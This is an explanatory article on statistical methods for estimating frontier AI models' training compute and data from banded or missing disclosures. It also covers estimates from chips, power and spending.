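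Midpoints work when bands are narrow. *Robust estimation of inequality from binned incomes* (von Hippel, Scarpino and Holas, 2014) cites a rule of thumb that a band should be narrower than 1.6 standard deviations. Midpoints then give nearly the right mean and overstate the variance by a fraction of about (w/σ)²/12, where w is the band's width and σ the standard deviation. For a band half a standard deviation wide, the overstatement is 2%. In the example above, a band of one order of magnitude is two standard deviations wide, so it breaks the rule. The EU's middle text band spans four orders of magnitude and would meet the rule only if token counts had a standard deviation of more than 2.5 orders of magnitude.

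Replacing ranges with their midpoints can badly distort an estimated relationship, as a medical simulation shows. *Semiparametric accelerated failure time models with time-varying covariates under partly interval censoring* (Bhaskaran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) simulates event times for 100 patients, with 30% of the times exact and the rest known only as ranges. Two of the patients' characteristics had true effects of 1 and −1. Filling in midpoints for the bands and ceilings gave estimates that averaged about 0.52 and −0.55, and the 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true effects. The paper's own method, which uses the interval likelihood, gave averages of about 1.00 and −1.05.

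Increasing the sample to 1,000 patients barely helped. Midpoints still gave about 0.60 and −0.61, with narrower confidence intervals around these wrong answers. A forecaster who collected ten times as many EU filings and used their midpoints could likewise get narrower intervals around wrong estimates.

Using midpoints doesn't always bias an estimate. *Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring*, a study of polyps that return after removal, found that midpoints gave an unbiased recurrence rate for the end of the trial, as long as the timing of examinations was unrelated to recurrence. When in the interval each polyp came back hardly affects the rate by then. According to the study, midpoints can still make the margin of error too small, because the calculation treats guesses as measurements.

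The other common shortcut is to drop the models that have no figure. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of 62 AI systems, found training compute for all 35 open-weight systems but only eight of the 27 closed ones. Suppose closed systems use ten times as much compute as open ones on average. Closed systems are 44% of the full sample but only 19% of the systems with figures, so dropping the rest would understate the geometric mean of compute by a factor of about 1.8.

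The loss is worse when a forecaster needs two measurements for the same system. The audit also covered METR's time horizons, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a time horizon and a compute figure, and all seven were closed.

Some models never reach the dataset, which statisticians call truncation. With censoring, the observer at least knows that the model exists. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed various compute thresholds using Epoch AI's list of notable models. Models qualify for the list on criteria such as being highly cited, widely used or expensive to train, so smaller models are more likely to be absent. Kumar and Manning warn that their central forecasts therefore lean towards a lower bound. They also left out data for 2024 because the list lagged behind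 releases by some months, and incomplete data for the final year could have looked like a slowdown.

A forecaster who knows a dataset's rule for including models can account for it by dividing each model's contribution to the likelihood by the probability that a model would be included. For a list that includes only models above 10^23 FLOP, that probability is 1 − F(23).

### Interval regression, Tobit and the Turnbull estimator

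Interval regression is the most useful of the standard methods for developer disclosures. It fits a straight line using the likelihood above, so it can use exact values, bands, floors and ceilings together. With log10 C as the outcome and release date as the predictor, the slope is the growth of compute in orders of magnitude a year, so a slope of 0.6 means that compute grows about fourfold annually.

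Stata's worked example uses fictional wages for 488 women, recorded only as ranges. Of these wages, 468 are in closed bands, 14 are below the lowest limit and six are above the highest. The regression still estimates that an extra year of schooling adds about $1,335 to annual pay.

Interval regression assumes that values scatter around the line in a bell curve, which wages do not, because a few are very high. In the example, taking the logarithm of wages greatly improved the fit, raising the log likelihood from −856 to −773. Taking the logarithm of training compute is sensible too.

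Stata's manual checks the result against an ordered probit model, which uses only the order of the bands and estimates its own cut-off points. This model fitted slightly better, with a log likelihood of −763. A much larger gap would have suggested that the bell curve was wrong. Ordered probit can't replace interval regression here because it ignores the bands' limits, so it can't produce an estimate in FLOP.

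A Tobit model is a simpler, related method for data in which many values sit at a single limit. Amemiya's *Tobit Models* traces it to economist James Tobin's 1958 study of household spending on durable goods. Spending can't fall below zero, and an ordinary regression ignores that limit. Tobit would suit token counts if every developer gave an exact figure up to 10 trillion and wrote "more than 10 trillion" above that. Real disclosures have different limits for different models, so interval regression is usually the better choice.

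Forecasters who don't want to assume a bell curve can use the Turnbull estimator, from *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data* (Turnbull, 1976). It finds the distribution, of any shape, that makes the observed ranges most likely.

In another made-up example, two models have compute between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, a third has between 3 × 10^24 and 10^26, and a fourth has more than 3 × 10^25. Turnbull showed that the best-fitting distribution puts all its probability in a few short stretches where ranges overlap. Here those stretches run from 3 × 10^24 to 10^25 and from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26. The first two models belong in the lower stretch and the fourth in the upper, while the third could be in either.

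The algorithm first splits that model evenly between the two stretches, which puts 2.5 of the four models, or 62.5%, in the lower one. It then splits the model again using that percentage, which raises the lower stretch's share to 65.6%. After a few more rounds, the share settles at two-thirds.

This example also shows why the method works poorly on small samples. The estimate assigns zero probability to compute above 10^26, even though one of the four models has no upper bound. It also doesn't show where the probability lies within each stretch, because moving it within a stretch leaves the likelihood unchanged. If every model uses the same non-overlapping bands, as on the EU form, the method returns the share of models in each band. For the 11 filings that Maynard compared, that would be 55% in the top text band and 45% in the middle one.

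The estimator's error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, according to *Fast approximations of pseudo-observations in the context of right-censoring and interval-censoring* (2021). Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many models, compared with four times for most standard methods.

*Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (Loots and Coolen, 2026) offers a more cautious method for predicting the next observation. It gives a lower and an upper probability, with the Turnbull estimate between them. These bounds were well calibrated in simulations of periodic inspections. A forecaster could use them as a range for the chance that the next frontier model exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

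The methods above treat compute as the outcome. Interval regression doesn't apply when compute is the predictor, as in a forecast of benchmark scores. *Semiparametric estimation of GLMs with interval-censored covariates via an augmented Turnbull estimator* (2026) uses a version of Turnbull's method to estimate the distribution of a predictor reported in ranges. The guarantee that this estimate converges to the true distribution assumes that exact values become steadily more common as the data grow, which hasn't happened with frontier models.

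### Updating an estimate of one model

A forecaster studying a single model often already has a rough estimate of its size. Bayesian updating combines that estimate, called the prior, with the new disclosure. If the disclosure gives a floor or ceiling, the forecaster removes the part of the prior distribution that it rules out and scales up the rest so that the probabilities again add to one.

As an illustration, suppose the prior for log10 C is normal with mean 25.7 and standard deviation 0.5. These numbers are made up and don't describe any particular model. The central estimate is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 73% chance that the model used less than 10^26. The forecaster then learns that C was indeed below 10^26:

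- The ceiling is z = (26 − 25.7) / 0.5 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean.
- The height of the standard bell curve at z, divided by the area to its left, is r = 0.333 / 0.726 ≈ 0.459.
- The new mean is 25.7 − 0.5 × r ≈ 25.47.
- The new standard deviation is 0.5 × √(1 − zr − r²) ≈ 0.36.

The central estimate falls to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Keeping the curve cut off at 10^26 is better than replacing it with an ordinary bell curve, because a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would still give a 7% chance of exceeding that ceiling.

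A ceiling also brings forecasters' estimates closer together. A forecaster with a prior mean of 26.3 and the same standard deviation would move to 25.69. The two forecasters' estimates start a factor of four apart and end a factor of 1.7 apart. Much of the remaining difference comes from their priors, so running the calculation with more than one prior is worthwhile.

Nearly all of the update disappears if a forecaster takes "most" in Anthropic's ceiling to mean that any one of the company's 2026 models had an 80% chance of being below 10^26 FLOP. The first prior already put that chance at 73%, so the mean moves only from 25.7 to 25.64.

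If a forecaster knows only the band that a model's size falls in, a simple choice is to spread the probability evenly across the band on a log scale. For a band of one order of magnitude, the middle 90% covers 0.9 of an order of magnitude, or 0.45 on either side of the centre. Since 10^0.45 is about 2.8, the 90% interval runs from the central estimate divided by 2.8 to the central estimate multiplied by 2.8. For example, a band from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP gives a central estimate of 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP and a 90% interval from 1.1 × 10^24 to 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

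That is about as precise as Epoch AI's "confident" estimates. The same method gives a factor of 63 for the EU's middle text band.

### Bounds on growth

No disclosure supports the assumption of an even spread, though it is convenient. Economists have developed an alternative called partial identification, which gives the full set of answers compatible with the data and a few stated assumptions.

Suppose developers disclose compute in bands that each span one order of magnitude, and a later model's band is k bands above an earlier model's. Growth is smallest if the earlier model was at the top of its band and the later one was at the bottom of its own, k − 1 orders of magnitude higher. Growth is largest in the opposite case, where the difference is k + 1 orders of magnitude. If n years passed between the models, the average annual growth factor was between 10^((k−1)/n) and 10^((k+1)/n).

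| Bands apart (k) | Years apart (n) | Lowest annual growth | Highest annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1× | 10× |
| 1 | 1 | 1× | 100× |
| 2 | 2 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 3 | 4 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 6 | 10 | 3.2× | 5× |

If two models a year apart fall in adjacent bands, growth over that year could be anywhere from zero to a hundredfold. A rise of three bands over four years narrows the range to between 3.2× and 10× a year, which includes the historical trend of about fourfold. The total uncertainty from the bands is the same however long the period, so a longer period gives a more precise estimate of annual growth.

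The calculation assumes that the bands are correct. Officials comparing the orders of magnitude that two developers report on the EU's Model Documentation Form may not know whether each developer rounded or truncated. If the developers may have used different methods, the limits become k − 1.5 and k + 1.5. A difference of three bands over four years would then be consistent with annual growth of 2.4× to 13×.

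Data on an additional model can narrow the estimated growth rate if the forecaster assumes that compute grew at a constant rate. Suppose one company's flagship was trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP at the start and between 10^26 and 10^27 five years later. These bands allow annual growth of 2.5× to 6.3×. If a flagship three years after the start used between 10^24 and 10^25, only rates from 3.2× to 4.6× fit all three bands. A forecaster who doubts that growth was steady should keep the wider range.

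Manski and Tamer (2002), in *Inference on Regressions with Interval Data on a Regressor or Outcome*, extended this kind of reasoning to relationships between two variables. For a banded predictor, they assume that the true value lies in its band, that the average outcome moves in only one direction as the predictor rises, and that the band's limits carry no further information about the average outcome once the true value is known. They need no assumption about where values fall within the bands.

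For example, suppose models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP average 130 on some capability index, and models between 10^26 and 10^27 average 150. If more compute never lowers the average score, a forecaster can conclude, without fitting a line to the data, that models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP must average between 130 and 150.

Bounds can be too wide to use, but Tamer (2010) argues in *Partial Identification in Econometrics* that data that are uninformative on their own can become useful when combined with theory. He recalls that the economist Marc Nerlove called the lack of a unique estimate the "fundamental defect" of an early version of the approach from 1944. That study narrowed its bounds by assuming that the best firm was at most five times as good as the worst. For AI, the equivalent might be an upper limit on how much compute a company's chips could have supplied.

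### The open top band

Such an outside limit is most valuable for a band with no upper bound. A forecaster can't calculate the average token count of models whose developers ticked "More than 10 trillion tokens" without assuming how quickly very large counts become rare. Income researchers have the same problem with top bands such as "$200,000 or more". In the Rancho Santa Fe school district in California, nearly half of households were in that band, according to *Estimation with Binned Data* (2012).

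Income researchers often assume that incomes in the top band follow a Pareto distribution. The chance of exceeding x is then proportional to x^(−α), so a smaller α makes very large values more common. If the band starts at L and α is above 1, the mean is L × α / (α − 1), which grows without limit as α falls towards 1. If α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite.

The median, L × 2^(1/α), is much more stable. So is the harmonic mean, L × (1 + 1/α), an average that gives very large values less weight. For a floor of 10 trillion tokens, the results in trillions are:

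| α | Mean | Median | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 12.6 | 13.3 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| 1.1 | 110 | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| 1 | Infinite | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 40 | 30 |

Researchers usually estimate α from the number of cases in each of the top two bands. Six of Maynard's filings fall in the top text band and five in the middle one, so the standard formula gives α = ln(11/6) / ln(10^4), or about 0.07. That would make the mean infinite and the median about 37,000 times the floor, which is absurd. The formula fails here because the middle band is so wide and the sample so small.

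To deal with such failures, von Hippel and colleagues use the harmonic mean by default and don't let α fall below 1. Their method would give 20 trillion tokens for the EU's top band. The filings have no effect on this plausible figure, which comes entirely from the minimum set for α.

These methods can work very well on income. *Estimation with Binned Data* fitted flexible curves to the bands for about 13,000 school districts and estimated mean incomes with a bias of 2% or less. But income data typically have 8 to 20 bands, while the EU form has three. When von Hippel and colleagues reduced the number of income bands to four, both of the methods they tested became inaccurate.

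Knowing the overall mean can remove the need for a tail assumption. *Better estimates from binned income data* (2017) uses this mean, which some surveys publish, to calculate the mean of the top band by subtraction. Suppose the European Commission announced that 11 filings averaged 12 trillion tokens, for a total of 132 trillion. If the five in the middle band averaged 2 trillion, the six in the top band would average about 20 trillion. The 2 trillion would still be a guess, but an error of 1 trillion in either direction would change the top band's average by less than 1 trillion.

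Without an overall mean or an outside ceiling, reporting a floor, or a median with the assumed α stated alongside it, is safer than reporting a mean.

### When developers choose what to reveal

The methods so far ignore why a developer discloses a figure in a particular form. For example, they use the fact that a model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, but not the developer's reasons for giving a floor when it could have given an exact figure.

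Heitjan and Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, worked out when it is safe to do this. They call data "coarse" when an observer sees only a set of possible values that includes the true one, as with rounded, censored or missing values. In Nielsen's example, some smokers report how many cigarettes they smoke and others how many packs.

The main condition is that the data are "coarsened at random", meaning that the chance of seeing a particular range is the same for every true value inside it. Heitjan and Rubin also require the parameters of the data to be distinct from those of the reporting process, so that a forecaster couldn't infer how large developers' models are just from learning how developers report.

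A compulsory form with fixed boxes passes the first test if every developer only ticks a box, because the tick is then the same for every true value in the band. The form may fail the test if developers can choose to add more information.

Suppose the top box contains 100 models, half trained on 12 trillion tokens and half on 40 trillion. Developers publish the exact count for 80% of the 12-trillion models but only 20% of the 40-trillion models. A forecaster would see 50 exact counts, 40 of which are 12 trillion, and 50 ticks with no count. Assuming that models with and without published counts are alike, the forecaster would expect ten of the 50 bare ticks to stand for 40 trillion tokens, when 40 of them actually do.

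Real developers have motives that could produce this pattern. A company may keep quiet about an unusually large training run to hide its plans from rivals, or because a figure near a legal threshold would attract attention. Anthropic has volunteered two statements about 10^26 FLOP, both times to say that models had fallen below it. Two statements are weak evidence, and other companies may have the opposite motive, since a record-breaking training run can impress investors.

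The 2026 audit, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, similarly warns against treating missing compute figures as random, because disclosure depends on whether a model is open or closed, on the developer's habits and on the date. Using bounds doesn't always avoid this problem. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) notes that, for missing predictors, Manski and Tamer's assumption that the limits carry no extra information implies that the data are missing at random. Bounds on growth between two models don't need that assumption, as long as each model's true value lies within its band.

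Even complete disclosure wouldn't remove every kind of selection, because developers also choose how much data to use. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which Anthropic has much better algorithms than xAI and can beat it with a modest dataset. If Anthropic only wants to lead, it has no reason to use more data. Comparing the two companies would then understate the effect of data and overstate the effect of better algorithms. The note estimates, as a first pass, that one observational estimate of algorithmic progress could be about nine times too high for this reason.

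### Allowing for silence

*Nonignorable missing data* describes two ways to account for why data are missing. A selection model adds an estimate of how likely a developer is to disclose a figure, given the figure's size. A pattern-mixture model allows disclosed and undisclosed figures to have different distributions.

With a selection model, silence itself becomes evidence. Return to the illustrative prior with a 27% chance that a model used more than 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a journalist asks the developer whether it did, and the developer declines to answer. If developers decline 80% of the time when the answer is yes but only 40% of the time when it is no, the chance rises to 43%:

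(0.27 × 0.8) / (0.27 × 0.8 + 0.73 × 0.4) ≈ 0.43

If developers decline equally often in both cases, the chance stays at 27%. The forecaster has to guess these rates, because nobody knows the true answers for the developers who declined. Past cases in which an exact figure came out later help somewhat, but they are few and company policies change.

A pattern-mixture model is easier to vary. In the audit's sample, a forecaster could start by assuming that the 19 closed systems without compute figures resemble the eight with them. If the 19 were half an order of magnitude larger on average, the average for all 62 systems would rise by a factor of 1.4. If they were a full order of magnitude larger, it would double. The forecaster can then work out how large the difference would have to be to change a conclusion, and judge whether that is plausible.

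An analyst can also make no assumption about the missing values. Suppose that five of the audit's 43 systems with figures were above 10^26 FLOP, and that all five were closed. (The five is made up, but the other counts are real.) Anywhere from none to all of the 19 systems without figures could also be above the threshold. The table shows how the estimated share of all 62 systems changes with the assumption.

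| Assumption about the 19 missing systems | Share above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 8% to 39% |
| They resemble all 43 systems with figures | 12% |
| They resemble the eight closed systems with figures | 27% |
| They are at least as likely to be above it as those eight | 27% to 39% |

Dropping the missing systems would give 12%, close to the bottom of the possible range. Comparing closed systems only with other closed systems more than doubles that estimate. Tamer recommends showing results under different assumptions in this way, and quotes Manski's principle that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." A forecaster who believes that companies disclose less about their largest models would use the last row, and one with no view on their motives would have to accept the first.

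## Estimating training compute from chips, operation counts and spending

Most of the compute figures that forecasters use in such calculations are estimates, and many come from Epoch AI's database. If a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI enters that figure. If not, it estimates the number of operations from the model's design and training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. When it has too little information for either method, it can infer compute from benchmark scores.

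The database's conventions affect comparisons between models. Its main compute figure includes the compute used to train any pretrained model that the developer built on, while fine-tuning compute has its own column. It counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although chips perform 8-bit operations much faster.

### Counting operations

Epoch AI prefers counting operations because the hardware method usually requires a guess about how efficiently the chips ran. For a language model, the calculation uses the number of active parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of training passes through it. If a paper describes the network without giving its parameter count, Epoch AI calculates the total layer by layer.

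Its worked example is the original transformer, a 2017 translation model whose basic design most language models still use. The network performs about 3.1 × 10^8 operations per token to make a prediction, and Epoch AI triples this to include the backward pass. Training took 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens in all:

3 × (3.1 × 10^8) × (7.5 × 10^9) ≈ 7 × 10^18 FLOP

The shorter formula, 6 × N × D, gives 9.6 × 10^18 with the model's 213 million parameters, which is almost 40% too high. About 62 million of those parameters are in tables that convert words into numbers, and the model looks them up without doing arithmetic on them. Leaving them out brings the result within 3% of the detailed count. Such tables normally hold a small share of a frontier model's parameters, so the error is much smaller there.

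Long texts cause an error in the other direction. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to relate each token to the others, and part of the computation this takes grows with the length of the text. The short formula leaves out this part. The omission hardly matters in the example, which assumes 20 tokens per text, but with texts of 2,000 tokens the same network would need nearly 50% more computation per token. The effect at a given length is smaller in larger networks.

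These errors are small compared with the uncertainty from not knowing the inputs. A forecaster can usually look up an open model's parameter count and often its token count, but developers publish neither for most closed frontier models.

### Chips, time and utilisation

The hardware method needs no information about the model itself:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

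Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so large training runs typically reach 30–50%.

OpenAI's ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, shows how the method works. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day, or of 250 for ten days. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used 16-bit numbers, for which a V100's peak speed is 125 trillion operations a second, and that utilisation was 30%. A day has 86,400 seconds:

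2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilisation the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22, so the usual range of utilisation changes it by less than a factor of two.

Forecasters can test the method on SmolLM3, because Hugging Face published enough for both calculations. Training used 384 H100 chips for 24 days. An H100's peak speed is about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a forecaster who assumed 40% utilisation would estimate 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting operations gives 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies utilisation of about 26%. That is slightly below the usual range, perhaps because the chips were idle for some of the 24 days. The chip-based estimate is therefore too high by a factor of 1.6, which is a small error by the standards of this field.

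The number format can matter more than utilisation. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a wrong guess doubles or halves the estimate. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one V100, but not which format they used or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units. Epoch AI thinks these details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

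Anyone who knows how much energy a training run used, such as the national authorities that can request the EU's Model Documentation Form, can also estimate chip-hours from that figure. Epoch AI estimates a training cluster's power draw by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the servers, and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads in a 2025 data centre. This gives about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, which is rated at 700 watts. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation takes about 69 million H100-hours, and so uses roughly 96 gigawatt-hours. Chips often draw less than their rated power, so the same energy could support a somewhat larger run.

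### Confidence grades

Epoch AI grades its estimates by how much it had to assume. The standard deviations in the table are its 90% intervals converted to the log10 C scale, assuming a normal distribution.

| Grade | 90% interval | Standard deviation of log10 C | What places a model there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 either way | 0.29 | The developer reported the figure or everything needed to calculate it, or only utilisation is missing |
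| Likely | A factor of 10 either way | 0.61 | Further details are ambiguous, such as MedBERT's number format |
| Speculative | A factor of 31 either way | 0.91 | The estimate depends almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported details, such as chips and training time |

GPT-4 is in the speculative group. Epoch AI had to estimate its hardware and training time from secondhand reports.

The grade affects any conclusion about whether a model crossed a compute threshold. Suppose the central estimate for a model is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The chance that it used more than 10^26 FLOP is 15% if the estimate is graded confident, 31% if likely and 37% if speculative. The difference between likely and speculative is proportionally much larger at higher thresholds. The chance that the model used more than 10^27 FLOP is about 2% with a likely estimate and 8% with a speculative one.

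Epoch AI gives each model a single grade for its compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on whichever recorded value is least certain. A model could therefore have a poor grade because Epoch AI had to guess its parameter count, even if the developer reported its compute exactly. A forecaster should check which value caused the grade before giving the compute estimate a wide interval.

### Which models have an estimate

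The grades help little with the newest models, because few of them have an estimate to grade. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, Our World in Data, 2026) charts training compute for notable models since 1950. Most of the points are Epoch AI's indirect estimates, and only a few are developers' own figures. About half the models have no estimate, so the chart omits them.

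Training compute estimates are scarcest for recent models, where forecasters need them most. Ritchie's timeline of leading models has no figures from developers, and as of December 2026, almost none of its models from the past year had even a rough outside estimate.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth of frontier training compute at four- to fivefold a year, but cautions in the same footnote that data on closed models is limited after early 2025. A forecaster who applies that rate to a flagship model from late 2026 is therefore extrapolating across more than a year and a half of poorly measured models.

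The EU summaries help little in estimating training compute, since they lack both the parameter counts needed to calculate the number of operations and the chips and training times needed to estimate compute from hardware. The alternative is to find out how much computing power a company has and then estimate how much of it could have been used to train one model.

### From a company's power supply to its chips

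OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it uses had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. These figures give forecasters an unusually good starting point. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the capacity into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed as OpenAI's chips when calculating with 8-bit numbers.

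An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million H100s. But some of OpenAI's chips are newer. A chip in one of Nvidia's GB200 systems draws about 2,090 watts and has the computing power of 2.5 H100s. With about three H100-generation chips for every two newer ones, the same power supports around 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's full model also includes some older chips, the delay between Nvidia selling a chip and OpenAI switching it on, and a small chance that the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling. Its median estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

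OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025, provides a check on the power-based estimate. Dividing that spending by plausible hourly prices and adjusting for growth during the year gives 1.64 million, which is very close to the estimate from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. OpenAI's computing power therefore grew 4.5-fold in 2025 according to the power method and 3.2-fold according to the spending method, a large difference for forecasts that extrapolate this growth.

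The evidence on other companies is weaker:

| Developer | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power disclosure |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A competitor's estimate of its power |
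| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | Not given | Its known data centres |

The competitor in Anthropic's row is OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI uses a wide interval to allow for possible bias. Some caution is reasonable because the memo puts Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, while press reports put its 2025 spending at only 42% of OpenAI's. Both figures could still be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

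Data centres help with these estimates because outsiders can study them one at a time. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. A second Amazon site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also uses, held about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic rents many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total above a million is believable.

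Chip sales give the broadest view but the least detail about who is training what. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the organization builds its chip sales database from financial reports, company disclosures and other sources. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. Google uses TPUs itself and rents them to customers, including Anthropic, so the shipments don't show how much of that computing power DeepMind received.

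Treating all of a parent company's chips as available for frontier models would overstate its AI lab's compute by a factor of about two or more. To estimate DeepMind's compute, Epoch AI starts with about 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned at the end of 2025 and estimates that 69% were running. Google has disclosed that around half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, but that half includes some use of DeepMind's own models. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 46% of the running chips, with an interval of 32% to 67%, and acknowledges that this involves "significant guesswork". At Meta, the systems that recommend posts and advertisements may use about half of the chips.

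### What the chips imply about one model

The size of a developer's chip fleet sets an upper limit on the compute available for a training run. If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 40 hours. Training one model on the whole fleet for 90 days would use 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

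That ceiling is very high. Combined with the floor of 10 trillion tokens from the GPT-6 Astra filing, it would limit the model to about 90 trillion active parameters, and no forecaster doubted that the model had fewer than that. The true ceiling is even higher because OpenAI continued to add chips in 2026.

Developers also train models on far fewer chips than they have. Epoch AI notes that Meta trained Llama 3 405B, one of the largest known runs of its time, on 16,000 H100s in 2024. By the end of that year, Meta had the equivalent of roughly 500,000 to 800,000 H100s. A forecaster who knew only that total could have overestimated the number of chips used for Llama 3 by a factor of 30 to 50.

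Estimates based on a single data centre can give tighter limits if the developer trained the model there. The Llama 3 case shows that the best evidence is a report of which cluster a developer used and for how long, since the hardware method can then replace the company-level estimate.

### What spending implies about one model

Spending figures are more up to date than power figures. Josh You's Epoch AI study, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023.

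Anthropic's $10 billion of spending in the quarter doesn't establish that its training runs are now enormous. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million H100-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs $139 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. If Anthropic had spent the full $10 billion on one run at that price, it could have bought about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. The spending figure is compatible with either run, or with a smaller one.

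The $2 price is now somewhat low. A transaction index put the H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives a price of $3.28 on the trading platform Ornn for 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier, and attributes the rise to a shortage of newer chips.

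| Price per H100-hour | Source of the price | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.30 | Three-year contracts, August 2025 | $90 million | 0.9% |
| $2.00 | Assumed | $139 million | 1.4% |
| $2.74 | Transaction index, October 2026 | $190 million | 1.9% |
| $3.28 | Ornn, September 2026 | $228 million | 2.3% |
| $3.53 | Median advertised price, October 2026 | $245 million | 2.5% |

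Using prices for newer chips gives a similar estimate. Renting an Nvidia B200 cost $9.52 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If a B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, that is $3.76 per H100-equivalent hour, and the run costs 2.6% of the quarter's spending. H100 prices rose again that week, according to the same report.

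Anthropic could be paying well below the market price, since it buys in bulk, has some older contracts and uses many Amazon and Google chips. It may also have paid more for capacity it needed at short notice. But at every price in the table, a run of 10^26 FLOP is only a small part of the budget. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP is therefore consistent with the company's spending, and is far more informative about those models than the spending is.

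#### When a developer reports a model's cost

A cost for one model would be much more useful than a company total, if the forecaster knows what it includes. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the chips and other hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. It estimated that the final training run used only $40 million of hardware value and energy, because the hardware remained useful afterwards. Dividing the purchase cost by an hourly chip price would therefore overstate the training compute about twentyfold.

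Across the frontier models in the study, training costs estimated from cloud rental prices were about twice as high as those based on the cost of owning the hardware. If a company quotes the cost of developing a model, the figure may also include salaries, which made up 29% to 49% of the total for the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail. They judged their cost estimates for single models accurate only to within a factor of three to four, or five for models trained on Google's TPUs. A forecaster who infers compute from cost should expect errors at least that large unless the developer also states the chip-hours.

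### Experiments and users

A company's compute spending covers research and serving users as well as the final training runs. OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget, or around $8 billion, on research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute that year and $2.7 billion on compute for serving users, so research took about 60% of the combined amount.

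If Anthropic's split was still the same in the third quarter of 2026, about $6 billion would have gone to research that quarter. That would pay for 43 runs of 10^26 FLOP at $2 an hour, or 24 even at the median advertised price of $3.53.

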